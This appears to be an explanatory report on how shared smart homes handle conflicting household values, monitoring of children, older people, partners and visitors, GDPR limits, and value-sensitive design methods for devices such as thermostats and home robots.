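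Household members disagreed about comfort, safety and enjoyment. One person was hot at a temperature that left another cold. Amanda Hall considered her son Ethan's shower a waste of water, but for him it was a time to sing and play. More information would not settle their disagreement, because neither of them is mistaken about how the shower feels.

When a good is contested, the designer should ask whose position will become the default and whether the others can still question it, but if the good is shared, the designer should ask how the family teaches and practises it. A light that switches itself off may save as much electricity as a child who learns to switch it off, but the child learns nothing about waste if the light is automatic. Hong and colleagues' design proposals draw on both points and mostly aim to keep settings open to challenge.

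Household members agree on thrift less than it first appears, though. Brandon considered it wasteful to heat water to 50°C, while Ashley suspected that his many connected devices were adding to the electricity bill. Both valued thrift, and each could use it to criticize the other. In the Lopez family, Melissa punished her sons for leaving lights on by making them go without lights at night, which frightened them. Their grandmother, who was more frugal and did not seem to know about the punishment, switched the lights off for the boys as she walked past, which saved electricity but undermined Melissa's lesson.

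What counts as waste also depends heavily on context, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. Fifteen parents mentioned 27°C as a commonly recommended setting for air conditioning. Angela Jackson followed that advice, and her children went to stay in their father's room, which he kept at about 22°C. Stephanie Anderson left the living-room television on at night so that her son, who was afraid of the dark, could sense that his family was nearby. A system that turned off unwatched televisions would have saved some energy but left him frightened.

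Participants also generally regarded using energy for fun as less legitimate than using it for other purposes, and parents often called children's long showers a bad habit to be corrected. A child who likes hot water can't argue that long showers save energy, but Brandon could say this about his devices. He admitted that he enjoyed tinkering with them, and although Ashley saw this largely as a hobby, it became part of how the home worked.

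### Pilots and passengers

Brandon and Ashley fit a distinction that Koshy, Park and colleagues drew five years earlier in *We Just Use What They Give Us* (2021), between *pilot users*, who introduce new functions to a smart home, and *passenger users*, who do not. Their survey on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, suggested that pilot-passenger relationships are common in homes with several users. From a series of one-hour interviews, they concluded that smart homes reflect the values of their pilots, which makes it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their daily lives.

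Hong and colleagues also cite Geeng and Roesner's 2019 study, *Who's In Control?*, among earlier evidence that household members often have unequal access to devices and an unequal say in configuring them and making decisions about them. These studies predate assistants built on large language models, but a newer assistant would not help a passenger much if it often failed to respond to her, as Google Home did in the Lee family.

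A 2024 review, *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments*, describes the relationship between pilots and passengers as a spectrum in which pilots try to accommodate passengers but put their own needs first. These roles can also shift. For *Empowering Privacy in the Connected Home*, Krämer (2022) interviewed 34 people and then followed six households for six months. He found that people divided the work around devices fluidly, sometimes by plan and sometimes not, and that these divisions helped create their roles. Henry Lee is an example, since he installed nothing yet became the person through whom his mother used the assistant.

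Passengers who cannot change the automation may still be able to avoid it. In *Control in Context*, Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 smart-home owners and interviewed eight of them about how they choose between an app, a voice command and the switch on the device. People moved between these depending on convenience, the task and how reliable each seemed, and they often used the physical control when something broke. Tyler's family did the same when their network failed, although he noticed that people can forget how to do things by hand after living with automation for a long time.

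A physical switch provides a backup and also protects household members who don't manage the smart home system, because anybody who can reach it can use it. According to the university OsloMet, Helene Fiane Teigen's 2024 study of Norwegian homes found that the people who introduce the technology often consider their partner's or children's wishes, for example by keeping the light switches.

In these studies, the pilot is usually a man. *Putting the gender back in digital housekeeping* (Rode and Poole, 2018) argues that technical skill only partly explains this, because whether and how people engage with technology at home also depends on the work they do to maintain a gender identity. Aagaard's interviews give this some support. Nadia, one of her participants, could have changed the music by adding the word "Google" to a request she was already making aloud. She asked her partner Erik to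 do it instead, because she thought of the system as his. Erik agreed: "What I started up, I get to control myself."

### Does automation add work, and for whom?

*Digital housekeeping* is the work of setting up and maintaining a networked home. In *More work for Big Mother*, Sadowski, Strengers and Kennedy (2024) argue that it may add to a household's work and strengthen the existing division of labour between men and women, because it takes up more of a man's time.

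The same robots can increase or reduce one partner's housework, depending on what the other gives up to look after them. Suppose a couple does 20 hours of chores a week, of which he does 8 and she does 12. Robots save one hour of chores but need three hours of his attention. If he counts those three hours as housework and still does 8 hours in total, he does only 5 hours of the remaining 19 hours of chores. She does the other 14, two more than before. If the three hours come out of his free time instead and he still does 8 hours of other chores, she does 11, one fewer than before.

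Sadowski and colleagues are also concerned with control from outside the home. They use "Big Mother" for a system that manages, monitors and makes a market out of domestic life under the guise of maternal care. Smart homes, they argue, promise people more control and choice while drawing them into new forms of automation, surveillance and trade in data. Their paper is a critical analysis and doesn't measure what happened in particular households, but it has fieldwork in its background. Strengers and Kennedy had earlier worked on *Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home* (2019), an ethnographic study of 31 Australian early adopters that identified increased digital housekeeping as one of three challenges for designers.

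In Aagaard's Danish study, men were mainly, and in many cases solely, in charge of the digital housekeeping, though many of the women also had access to the control software, for instance on their phones. Martens and colleagues cite the study for homes where everyone who wanted control had it, but it supports a weaker claim. Aagaard visited 15 households in autumn 2020 and spoke to 14 men and 12 women. Some of the women valued their access. Susanne, for example, checked from her bed every night that the front door was locked. But Tina said she would like to be able to set the technology up herself, and that her partner, Martin, always ended up doing it.

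Part of the difference probably comes from how control is defined. It can mean operating a device, as Susanne can with the lock, configuring the system, as Tina wants to, or owning the account. In one home, the husband, John, said that Google Assistant allowed only one owner of the "home", and that he was the owner. As a joke, he had programmed it to call him "Lord and Master", but his wife, Connie, said that only he could tell the assistant to configure the devices. Access to an app can therefore be widespread even in homes where one person decides what the app does.

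Some of the women showed little interest in any kind of control. Ida did not bother to download the app for the new lights and at first asked her partner to turn them on every time. Several women told Aagaard that they would not install such technology if they lived alone.

The men in Aagaard's study did think about their partners. Connie has joint pains and trouble remembering things, so John programmed a small cube that turns off the kitchen lights, locks the front door and draws the blind when she shakes it at night. Martin gave Tina a button for the music because she disliked talking to the assistant. Some couples spoke of a "wife acceptance factor", meaning how likely a woman was to tolerate a new device. This mostly concerned how the device looked, such as a router with four antennae on top of the television stand. It gave women a say over purchases, but a partner can have that say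 and still take no part in choosing the settings.

Aagaard's evidence on chores is mixed. Adam had hardly ever watered the plants until sensors began to notify him, after which his wife, Cecilie, watered them only when he told her to. He had also come to love vacuuming and mowing now that robots did them. But Erik and Nadia thought the technology had strengthened their existing roles, because Erik had always handled anything technical and there was now more of it. Most participants denied that the division of housework had changed, although many of the men said they spent more time on digital housekeeping. Some of the Norwegian women in Teigen's study wanted the men to do more of the traditional chores.

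Aagaard quotes Sadowski and colleagues' argument and agrees that digital housekeeping risks reinforcing traditional roles, but adds that it can also change who does a task and involve real care for other people. The remaining differences come partly from method. Sadowski and colleagues look at the companies behind the system as well as the people in the home, and a company can decide what data an app collects even when a couple shares the app equally. Interviews with couples will reveal acts of consideration that an analysis of the industry leaves out. Neither paper measured working hours, and Aagaard says her study is too small to settle how the technology affects the time men and women spend on housework.

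### How common are these conflicts?

In-home studies are good at showing that something happens and how, but small samples of volunteers cannot establish how often. The Smiths' account is enough to prove that an automatic schedule can create work for the person it was supposed to relieve, and it also shows how that happened in their home.

Four of the 21 Taiwanese families described grandparents intervening in how the household used energy. Even if the researchers had chosen those families at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share among similar families would run from about 5% to 42%. In fact, they recruited families who already had some smart-home experience, mostly in northern Taiwan and with relatively high incomes, and all the couples were heterosexual. Open-ended interviews may also undercount conflicts, because a parent who did not mention one may still have had one.

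Aagaard's sample has a similar limit. She recruited nine households through Facebook groups for smart-home enthusiasts, and only men answered. The other six came through participants' referrals and her own network. A study that begins with enthusiastic men will probably find many homes where a man is in charge of the technology. It may also miss homes where a partner's objections kept the technology out, or where the couple separated. Twelve of the women took part with their partners, and some may have been more tactful than they would have been alone.

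Larger surveys do not automatically solve this problem. Open Home Foundation's *Anonymous and open to all* describes an English-only survey of people who use Home Assistant, a smart-home platform. The survey closed in early February 2025 with 8,616 responses. Most respondents said that an interest in technology had led them to create a smart home, so most are likely to be pilots. If thousands of pilots reported that their households were content, that would only show what pilots believe. Brandon might well have said that his household was content with his water heater. The survey by Zaidi and colleagues is more recent but had only 43 respondents, all of them smart-home owners.

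Youssef, Beruscha and Hornecker (2024) came closer to the right design by studying 35 people in 16 shared homes, including both those who set up and maintained the technology and the others who lived with it. To estimate how common conflicts are, researchers would need to do the same with a much larger sample, chosen without regard to enthusiasm for technology, and question each member separately. They would also need to ask what people do as well as whether they disagree. Ashley now adjusts the heater before every shower and gets her hot water, so if a survey asked whether she and her husband were in conflict over it, she might truthfully answer no.

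## What happens when the system watches some members on behalf of others?

Ashley Smith could feel that Brandon had turned the water heater down. People have much less evidence of what a device is doing when it monitors them, because the result appears on somebody else's phone. A camera, a location app or a home robot can collect information about one member of a household and pass it to another, and the person monitored may not know what it passed on or who received it. Martens and colleagues call systems in this role guardians, and ask where caring for someone ends and controlling them begins. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy helps to answer that question for particular cases.

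### Contextual integrity and a crying teenager

Nissenbaum set out the theory, called contextual integrity, in 2004. On her account, privacy requires information to flow in ways that fit the norms of the setting, not to stay secret. A doctor may discuss a patient's rash with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. A full description of a flow has five parts: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or with permission. Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

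Suppose a home robot hears 15-year-old Leila crying in her bedroom and could send a message to a parent. The *subject* is Leila, but if she reads aloud the text that upset her, the friend who wrote it is a subject too. The *sender* is the robot. Her brother could have been the sender if he had heard her through the wall and told their mother, but Leila knows he is there, can ask him to keep quiet, and can be angry with him afterwards. The *recipient* could be her mother, both parents, everyone who has the family's app, or the company that stores the recordings. Leila may want her mother and dread her father, but a robot that reports to the account holder will message whichever parent set it up.

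The *type of information* needs care because the robot detects a sound and infers a mood. It could report that Leila may want company, that she has cried for 20 minutes, or exactly what she sounded like. Depending on the *terms*, the robot could report automatically, answer only when a parent asks, or first ask Leila whether she wants somebody to come. Asking her is probably the easiest improvement a designer could make, since it takes a few seconds and also lets her choose the recipient.

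Nissenbaum first judges a flow of information by the norms people already follow in the setting, and presumes that a departure from them is a violation. But existing norms can be bad or out of date, so she also asks whether the new flow would serve the purposes of the setting better. Automatically reporting all crying would break the norms of many families with teenagers, and it might not protect Leila, who could cry somewhere else. But if she says she has taken an overdose, the purpose of keeping a child safe clearly favours telling an adult at once, whatever she would prefer.

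Most cases fall between these two. Levinson, Abbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Insights on Robots for Safeguarding Children*, interviewed eight specialists from robotics, child technology, psychology and psychiatry. They agreed that robots should not be responsible for judgement calls, but thought robots could help the people who protect children. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because a robot that hears crying and does nothing is also acting on somebody's judgement. If the robot always reports Leila's crying, the parent makes the judgement, but only after learning that she was crying. If it always asks Leila, she makes the judgement, which is dangerous if she is at risk and claims to be fine. If a parent is the reason she is crying, the robot needs to tell another adult, whom somebody must have named in advance.

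The theory also requires norms to compare an information flow with. These are fairly settled in a hospital, but Leila and her mother may hold different norms about what happens behind a bedroom door. Contextual integrity can help pinpoint their disagreement, but it does not determine whose norm counts.

### Children and teenagers

The case for monitoring is strongest for young children, who need protection and cannot arrange it themselves. Martens and colleagues also mention parents' peace of mind and convenience, such as checking, before starting dinner, whether someone has caught the bus. But monitoring can become something people expect of a good parent. Martens and colleagues cite research on wearable devices for infants, which companies already market as the "responsible and sensible" choice, making parents who don't use them look careless.

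In *Our business, not the robot's*, Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024) asked families at a science museum in Indiana how much a robot should be allowed to notice and tell. Eight families took part, but the researchers analysed only six, because children under 7 could not engage meaningfully with the questions and one pair, an aunt and niece, did not live together. Participants met Haru, a tabletop prototype from the Honda Research Institute, and considered invented situations in a kitchen, a dining room and a child's bedroom. They judged each situation twice, once as a plain story and once with an explanation of the sensors the robot was using. Parents and children first answered separately, then had 15 minutes to agree on joint answers.

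Before they talked, parent and child agreed on about half of the 36 questions, and the children were significantly more willing to say yes to the robot. The joint answers differed significantly from the children's original answers but not from the parents'. In the bedroom, the joint answer followed the parent's 64% of the time and the child's 20%. In the kitchen, it followed the child's 60% of the time and the parent's 30%. Parents therefore had the most influence over the room that belongs most to the child, but because they were more cautious, they would mostly have used that influence to restrict the robot.

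One question was whether Haru could tell a girl's parents, if they asked, that she had eaten an extra cookie. One daughter said yes, but her mother objected: "A robot doesn't need to tattle on you." The mother wanted to hear the truth from her daughter, and suspected that the robot might have its own version of it. In Nissenbaum's terms, she did not mind the type of information or the recipient, herself, but she rejected the robot as the sender.

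The same mother let her daughter decide whether a robot should be allowed to use pictures of a boy's frown to recognise that his homework confused him. The daughter was comfortable with this if the robot was her "personal one", and her mother agreed on the understanding that the pictures would not be passed on. All the families refused to let Haru tell a toy company that a child wanted a big purple car.

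Only six families took part, and they were imagining life with a robot they had met that day. With a sample this small, the lack of a significant difference between the parents' answers and the joint answers does not show that they were the same. The conversations are more informative than the percentages because they show what changed people's minds. One daughter was at first willing to let Haru tell someone else a girl's favourite cookie, but then reasoned that if the girl wanted somebody to know, she would tell them herself.

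For *Snitches Get Unplugged*, Levinson, Nippert-Eng and colleagues (2024) held focus groups with teenagers about three fictional situations, each involving a child and a robot called Haru. The teenagers mainly wanted control over their information and over when the robot acted on its own. They also saw Haru partly as a social being with which a user has to manage a relationship. If teenagers confide in a robot as they would in a friend, a report to their parents may feel like a betrayal in a way that a smoke detector's alert would not. A companion robot therefore needs stricter limits on what it passes on than a device that nobody talks to.

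Haru is a prototype, but many parents already track their children by phone. For *My mom just wants to know where I am* (2022), Sukk and Siibak interviewed 20 Estonian children aged 8 to 13 who knew their parents tracked them. They also used Q methodology, in which participants rank statements by how well each fits their view and researchers group those with similar rankings. They identified three outlooks, which they named the Compliant Child, the Autonomous Child and the Privacy-Sensitive Child. The children saw their parents as confidants and did not think tracking breached their privacy, but they expected the family to negotiate the boundaries.

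Martens and colleagues cite this work as evidence that young children often value parental surveillance. That claim is stronger than the finding that surveillance did not breach their privacy, since a child can put up with a tracker without valuing it. Because all 20 children knew about the tracking, their answers are not evidence of how a child feels on discovering it by accident. Parents may also not be the only ones who receive the data. Napp (2023), in *The communicative construction of families*, a thesis by the same first author under a new surname, points out that companies also collect data on families' media use, often without the families knowing.

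A larger study, the preprint *Tracking Teens*, covers 525 Dutch parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 18. Nearly all the parents (99.6%) tracked at least one of their child's location, school activities and finances. Most of the teenagers considered tracking legitimate, but they considered location tracking less so. Parents who tracked more scored higher on factors associated with control and fear, while tracking was unrelated to the teenagers' well-being.

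This is limited reassurance that ordinary tracking does no great harm. Only about two of the 525 parents tracked nothing, so the researchers could compare more tracking with less but had almost no untracked teenagers for comparison. They also studied the families at a single point in time. If tracking helped some teenagers and harmed others, the study could still find no link to well-being on average.

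Families distinguish between kinds of watching. *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026) reports two studies in which families repeatedly compared a robot for family communication to a baby monitor. It recommends guardrails that separate "checking in" from "watching over", and proposes *negotiated visibility*, in which parents and children both shape what can be seen, when, and by whom. Leila might agree that her mother can check whether she is home on school nights but not at weekends, and that her father can ask her mother. Such an agreement is much closer to what the Estonian children expected than a single switch for tracking.

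### Older people and those who care for them

Monitoring can let an older person stay in her own home for longer, which may matter more to her than any privacy she gives up. It also helps her carers. A son who lives an hour away may sleep better if a sensor will alert him when she falls. But monitoring can also take away some of the control she used to have over her own life, for example if her family starts discussing her bathroom visits. Older adults value being in control, and the technology designed for them does not always reflect this.

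A robot may reduce the privacy of the person being watched more than a single sensor does. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, consider social robots a greater threat to privacy and security than traditional smart home devices, because the robots collect extensive data, have humanlike features and can interact with their surroundings. Martens and colleagues describe balancing a person's autonomy and privacy with the care needed as body or mind declines. They think surveillance can benefit the person if it respects their dignity and independence.

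How much privacy a person loses to a fall detector depends partly on its false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman falls on 10 days out of 1,000, and her detector catches 95% of the falls but raises a false alarm on 2% of the other 990 days. It will produce on average 9.5 correct alarms and 19.8 false ones, so about two alarms in three are false. If every alarm opens a live camera view on her son's phone, he will see her about 20 times when nothing has happened, perhaps while she is undressing. If the device first asks aloud whether she is all right, and opens the camera only when she doesn't answer, she can prevent most of these intrusions by answering. However, asking first causes a short delay when she really has fallen, and it works badly if she is deaf or easily confused.

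Who receives the reports matters as much here as it did for Leila. As many as one in ten older adults in Canada experience abuse, which can be psychological or financial. A daughter who manages her mother's care may also manage her mother's money, and a daily record of who visits and when the house is empty would help a dishonest carer as much as an honest one. An older person therefore needs a say in choosing the recipient, ideally while she can still judge the people concerned.

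### Partners

Parents are responsible for their children, but partners are not usually responsible for each other in the same way, so monitoring between them needs a better justification. Martens and colleagues note that researchers often classify surveillance of a partner as a form of intimate partner violence rather than care. But a man with epilepsy may want his wife to get an alert if he has a seizure, and many couples share their locations to coordinate dinner. These arrangements are acceptable because the monitored partner wanted them and can end them without fear.

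Krämer describes a businessman convicted of harassment after spying on his estranged wife through a wall-mounted iPad. Krämer notes that household members can misuse such devices even when the original purpose was harmless.

Shared accounts can make such misuse easy. Suppose a man sets up the front-door lock, the hallway camera and the heating in his own name, and later moves out. Unless somebody changes the account, he is still the registered owner. Without hacking anything, he can check the lock's log to see when his wife leaves and returns, watch her visitors arrive, and turn off her heating from another town. When the house goes cold, she may think the boiler is faulty, much as Tyler's wife thought her voice assistant was broken.

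This is hard to design against because the features that protect a frightened partner annoy a happy couple. *It becomes more of an abstract idea, this privacy* (Kraemer, Chalhoub and colleagues, 2023) reports on the six households from Krämer's thesis, who had chosen their own smart devices. Privacy usually came up in these families as part of an everyday concern, and rarely as a separate topic. The products were designed for someone to assign roles in advance, but roles in these homes were fluid. Kraemer and colleagues conclude that restrictive access controls do not suit shared homes, and they want designs that let people establish and change their roles over time.

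The researchers chose to study how families coordinate successfully, but they accept that designers must also anticipate people who cannot or will not compromise. A shared password is convenient in a home where everyone trusts each other, but it gives a controlling partner access to everything, and the product cannot reliably distinguish between the two homes. Designers therefore have to decide whether it is worse to mistake a trusting home for a controlling one or the reverse. An occasional reminder of who can see the cameras seems worthwhile, because it takes a trusting couple a minute and may be how a woman first learns that her former husband still has access.

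Researchers have difficulty finding out what monitored partners think. Someone who doesn't know her partner is watching her can't report it, and someone who does know may not be free to speak, particularly if the researcher interviews the couple together. A lack of complaints from a home is therefore weak evidence that the monitoring there is harmless.

### Visitors, care workers and cleaners

A visiting nurse, a weekly cleaner and Leila's friends all enter a home whose system they had no part in choosing. The family may have good reasons to record them. A baby cannot report a neglectful sitter, and a man with dementia may be unable to say who took his bank card. Footage can also clear a worker the family wrongly accuses.

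For the cleaner, however, the home is a workplace. If she could lose her job for objecting to a camera, her agreement to it means little. A family might also install the camera to guard against burglars and later use it to check how long she sat down. The subject, sender and recipient of the footage are the same, but the terms have changed, because the family is now using it to supervise her work and she agreed at most to its use as evidence of a burglary. The nurse has an additional problem if she is near a smart speaker when a colleague rings her about another patient, because that patient has no connection with the house.

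None of the studies above set out to interview cleaners, nurses or babysitters. Kraemer and colleagues mention earlier work on what a device's main users owe to bystanders, and note that research comparing the two groups can seem to find differences that only law could reduce. The museum families offer some indirect evidence. Parents there disliked questions that left it unclear who would receive a child's information. A visitor to a home also can't tell who will receive her information, because she does not know who has the app.

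A family that employs someone could at least tell her before her first day where the cameras are, what the footage is for and when they will delete it. She could then turn down the job before depending on it, or object if the family later used the footage for something else, though her consent would still not be freely given.

### Protective measures and how they fail

Designers have several ways to protect people whom a system monitors, and each helps some of them more than others.

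| Measure | Whom it mainly helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visible recording status | Visitors and anyone else in the room | People miss the signal, or see it and cannot object |
| Separate accounts | Teenagers, lodgers and others who want privacy from the rest of the household | The owner can still read them, or people share passwords |
| Consent that expires | Growing children, separating couples | People renew without thinking, or under pressure |
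| Limits on what the system reports | Teenagers and older people | The limit hides something that mattered in an emergency |
| A safe way to leave a shared account | Partners and former partners | The owner finds out, or the person who leaves loses control of the home |

A recording light shows visitors that a device is recording but gives them no way to stop it. Even knowing may make little difference, since explaining the robot's sensors did not significantly change the museum families' answers overall. The explanations did matter in some conversations. One mother was willing to let her son decide whether a robot could know that a soccer ball needed putting away, but both said no once they learned that it would save pictures of the bedroom. A physical shutter over the lens is better than a light because anyone in the room can close it and see that it is closed.

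Separate accounts can stop one member of a household from reading what another has told a shared robot. But an account protects a teenager from her parents only if they cannot open it as owners, and some parents of younger children will reasonably insist on having access. Visitors do not have accounts, so they do not get this protection.

Consent to monitoring should have an expiry date because the reasons for monitoring change. A tracker that makes sense for an 8-year-old on her first walk to school may be hard to justify at 14, but if nobody has to renew it, it may stay on. Someone also has to decide what happens when consent runs out. The system could safely stop sharing a teenager's location. But if a fall detector switched off because a woman with dementia had not renewed her consent, the result could be fatal, so someone she appointed earlier should probably decide whether to renew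 it.

Limits on reporting require the least effort from the person they protect. If the fall detector cannot transmit video, the woman does not need to notice a light, manage an account or refuse her son. The limit works best as a fixed restriction outside the AI model, because a model that plans a robot's actions may rank privacy below helpfulness. It should also hold even if everyone else in the family would vote to lift it. The objection is that someone will eventually need the missing detail, such as a paramedic who wants to know how she fell. The device could store a short recording and release it only after an emergency call, but people with access to the device might then look for the recording.

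A safe way to leave a shared account is the hardest measure to get right. If the system notifies the account owner that his wife has removed her phone, the notice may put her in danger. Even if it doesn't notify him, she may be unable to heat the house without his account. She needs a way to cut off his remote access and keep a copy of the logs in case she goes to the police. But a button that lets one partner lock out the other would be just as useful to an abuser, who often knows the settings best. Giving the button to whoever is in the house would help a woman whose husband has moved out, but not one who has fled and left him inside. No automatic rule handles both cases, so a maker probably needs trained staff to review each one.

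### How far data protection law reaches inside the home

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over data about them, but under Article 2(2)(c) it does not apply when a natural person processes data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". This household exemption probably covers a mother who checks her daughter's location, but it does not cover the company that runs the tracking app, because under recital 18 the regulation applies to those who provide the means for such household processing.

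The Court of Justice of the European Union limited the exemption in its *Ryneš* judgment of December 2014. František Ryneš had installed a camera after repeated attacks on his family's home. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When someone broke a window, the footage helped police identify two suspects, and one of them challenged the recording. The Court held that surveillance that even partly covers a public space is not a purely personal or household activity. It added that the law could still take into account Ryneš's legitimate interest in protecting his property and family. The case arose under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR words the exemption almost identically.

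A doorbell camera that films the pavement is therefore likely to fall under the GDPR. The judgment did not address a camera that points only at a nanny in the living room, and it is debatable whether employing her makes the recording more than a household activity. Even when the household exemption applies, other laws can apply too. The businessman with the iPad was convicted of harassment. Krämer also describes how German authorities classified My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected talking doll, as an illegal transmitting device that could be used to spy on children.

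Household members can also use the GDPR against the maker of a device when they cannot use it against each other. Leila could ask the robot's maker for a copy of the data the company holds about her. Her request may conflict with the interests of the rest of the family, because a recording from her bedroom could include her brother's voice. Under Article 15(4), the copy must not adversely affect other people's rights.

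## How can designers find out what each member values?

A designer who wants to limit what a robot reports about Leila has to learn what she and her family care about, and some of them may never have put it into words. Value-sensitive design (VSD) offers a procedure for this. In conceptual investigations, a team works out whom a device affects and what the values at stake mean. In empirical investigations, it studies those people and how they live. In technical investigations, it examines how particular features help or hinder those values.

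### One thermostat, three investigations

Suppose a company is designing a thermostat with a motion sensor in each room and wants to know how it would suit Leila's household. Her grandmother has moved in, so five people now live there.

The team begins by listing stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to think of as many groups of indirect stakeholders as they can, then check the list against what they find in the field. Leila's father is a direct stakeholder because he will run the app. Her grandmother is an indirect stakeholder because she never touches the controls, but she is at home all day, so the thermostat probably affects her most. *About VSD*, a short introduction by the method's developers, mentions "stakeholder tokens" that also help teams notice people they have excluded. Here the excluded person could be Leila's brother, if his parents tell the company he is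 too young to care about the heating.

The team lists the likely benefits and harms for each person and matches them to values. A lower bill serves thrift, a cold bedroom threatens comfort and perhaps health, and a record of movement in each room threatens privacy. Each value then needs a working definition of a few sentences, and the wording can favour one member over another. Leila likes her room at 23°C so that she can do her homework in a T-shirt. She is thrifty if the team defines thrift as "using no energy that benefits nobody", but not if it chooses "using as little energy as possible".

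Friedman and colleagues recommend distinguishing between the designers' own values, the values the project has openly committed to, and the values of stakeholders. In a VSD project to simulate urban growth, the designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had committed to treating competing views even-handedly. The team therefore scheduled regular design reviews to check its own work. A thermostat engineer who worries about climate change may need a similar check.

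In interviews, the team asks for a judgement and then a reason. Is it all right for the thermostat to record movement in your room, and why? Friedman and colleagues imagine an older person who objects to a video system in her home. Asked why, she says she doesn't mind her family knowing she has visitors, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asked why again, she says she may have a new friend who is none of their business. A designer who heard only her objection might have dropped the system, but her reasons suggest a sensor that tells the family she has company without identifying anyone.

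Discussing a concrete situation and varying one aspect at a time usually works better than asking direct questions such as "What is privacy?", because people cannot readily describe many of the concepts they hold. An interviewer could ask Leila whether her family may see how much heat the house used this month, how much her bedroom used this week, and when somebody moved about in her bedroom last night. The point at which she says no is more useful to a designer than a general statement that she values privacy.

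The technical investigation might start with how the thermostat decides that nobody is home. If it assumes the house is empty once every registered phone has left, it will turn the heating down on weekdays while Leila's grandmother, who has no smartphone, is in the living room. Motion sensors would partly fix this, but she sits very still when she reads, and sensors sensitive enough to detect her would also record when Leila gets up at night. For such trade-offs, Friedman and colleagues suggest writing down which values are in tension and who gains or loses. They also advise against treating most tensions as either-or choices, since a tension often only narrows the range of workable designs. For example, putting the more sensitive sensor only in the living room might satisfy both Leila and her grandmother.

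### From a value to a requirement

In 2013, van de Poel described a values hierarchy, which designers can use to turn a value such as thrift into something an engineer can build. The value is at the top, followed by the norms that serve it, and then by design requirements specific enough to test. The designer makes each level more specific than the one above, and can explain each requirement by the norm it serves and each norm by a value.

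Two people can start from the same value and end up with incompatible thermostats, as in this invented example.

| Level | Leila's father | Leila's grandmother |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Thrift | Thrift |
| Norm | Nobody heats an empty room | The household picks one modest temperature and leaves it alone |
| Design requirement | Lower a room to 16°C after 20 minutes without movement | Hold every room at 19°C, and ask for confirmation before any change |

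A company that compared only the values would see no disagreement. If it compared only the requirements, it might compromise by setting empty rooms to 17.5°C. This would break the grandmother's norm, as 16°C would, and save less than the father wants.

The team can make more progress by asking each member why they hold their norm. The grandmother may believe that reheating a cold room uses more fuel than keeping it warm. That is a factual claim, and it is usually wrong because a cooler room loses heat more slowly. A trial over a few similar weeks could show her what the family would save. But if she dislikes walking into cold rooms or is tired of relatives arguing over the dial, no measurement would change her mind.

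Designers make a choice at each step down the hierarchy, because they cannot deduce one level from the level above. The father's norm does not specify 16°C or 20 minutes, and another father with the same norm might choose 12°C and an hour. The team should be able to say which norm each figure serves, and it should let the household change the figures.

### Dams, flows and the household of five

Friedman and colleagues describe a technique, called value dams and flows, for deciding which possible features to build. The team first removes any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to. These objections are the dams. The team then prioritizes the remaining options that many people find appealing, which are the flows. Researchers have not settled how small the share should be, but projects have used roughly 7–10%.

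Miller and colleagues used dams and flows in 2007 at a large software company that wanted its employees to share knowledge and code. The team had to balance people's reputations and privacy against colleagues' awareness of what they were doing. It used the technique to choose both technical features, such as anonymous posts and feedback on how often people used a contribution, and company policies, such as whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews. A household could also pair a feature with a house rule, such as that nobody looks at the thermostat's movement record without asking.

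The threshold causes trouble in a home because it gives every member of an ordinary family a veto. In Leila's household, a single objector is 20% of the stakeholders. One person's objection falls below a 10% threshold only in a household of at least 11 people, and below a 7% threshold only in a household of at least 15.

This makes a home much harder to design for than a company where the same share of people object. Suppose 5% of people strongly object to any given feature. In a company of thousands, that is below the threshold, so the team can build every feature. In a household of five whose members object independently, the chance that at least one objects to a given feature is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so the dams would block nearly a quarter of the features.

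A veto is right for some features. If Leila strongly objects to a camera in her bedroom, it should not matter how many relatives want one. But a veto works badly for a choice that the household cannot avoid. If her father strongly objects to any living-room temperature above 20°C and her grandmother to any below 21°C, their vetoes rule out every setting. People also have more reason to exaggerate at home than in a large company, because one member of a family of five can block a feature by calling a mild dislike a strong objection, while one employee among thousands gains little by doing so.

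The team could raise the threshold to 25%, so that two people must object before a feature is rejected. A lone objector would then have no protection, and in a home that person may be the only one the feature monitors. For such features, it may be better to drop the percentage and give the veto to whoever the device would watch. This fits Friedman and colleagues' advice to prioritize people whom a system affects strongly. In a study of phone apps that let parents monitor teenagers, researchers used dams and flows to identify when an app should not collect certain data about a teenager at all.

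### What researchers have tried in homes

VSD has led to working software outside the home, including the shared system at Miller's company and an add-on for managing cookies in the Mozilla browser. VSD projects for the home have mostly stopped at findings, prototypes or proposals.

In *User values of smart home energy management system*, Tuomela, Iivari and Svento (2019) applied VSD's empirical investigation to 28 families. They studied technology that monitors and automates a home's energy use, mainly for heating. They used sensory ethnography, which studies daily life through what people feel, see, hear and smell. Pink, Leder Mackley and colleagues had already used this method in the design of sustainable technology, in *Applying the Lens of Sensory Ethnography to Sustainable HCI*. The method suits heating because people notice a draught or a warm floor more readily than they can define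 comfort.

The families associated the systems with saving money, sustainability, comfort and security. Some users also valued stimulation, creativity and autonomy, and the researchers found that these could conflict with the values of other family members and with those built into the products. For instance, a person who enjoys experimenting with the heating needs a system that allows it, but the experiments also affect everyone else in the home.

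Tuomela, Iivari and Svento (2020) describe experience in the home as social, negotiated and shared in *Warmth is more than temperature, it is a feeling*. They found that comfort at the centre of the home is not open to compromise, while other areas offer room to manage energy. A design that lowers the temperature equally everywhere would ignore this difference.

*Drivers and Barriers to the Adoption of Smart Home Energy Management Systems* (Tuomela, Iivari and Svento, 2021) gives more detail, apparently about the same 28 households. The researchers interviewed them in autumn 2018, mostly in northern Finland. Eleven had just bought a system, eight had owned one for two to four years, and nine had considered buying one but decided against it. The systems adjusted the heating to suit the household's settings, the weather forecast and the price of electricity. This shifts some demand away from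 peak hours, which can make better use of renewable energy and reduce the need for polluting reserve power plants.

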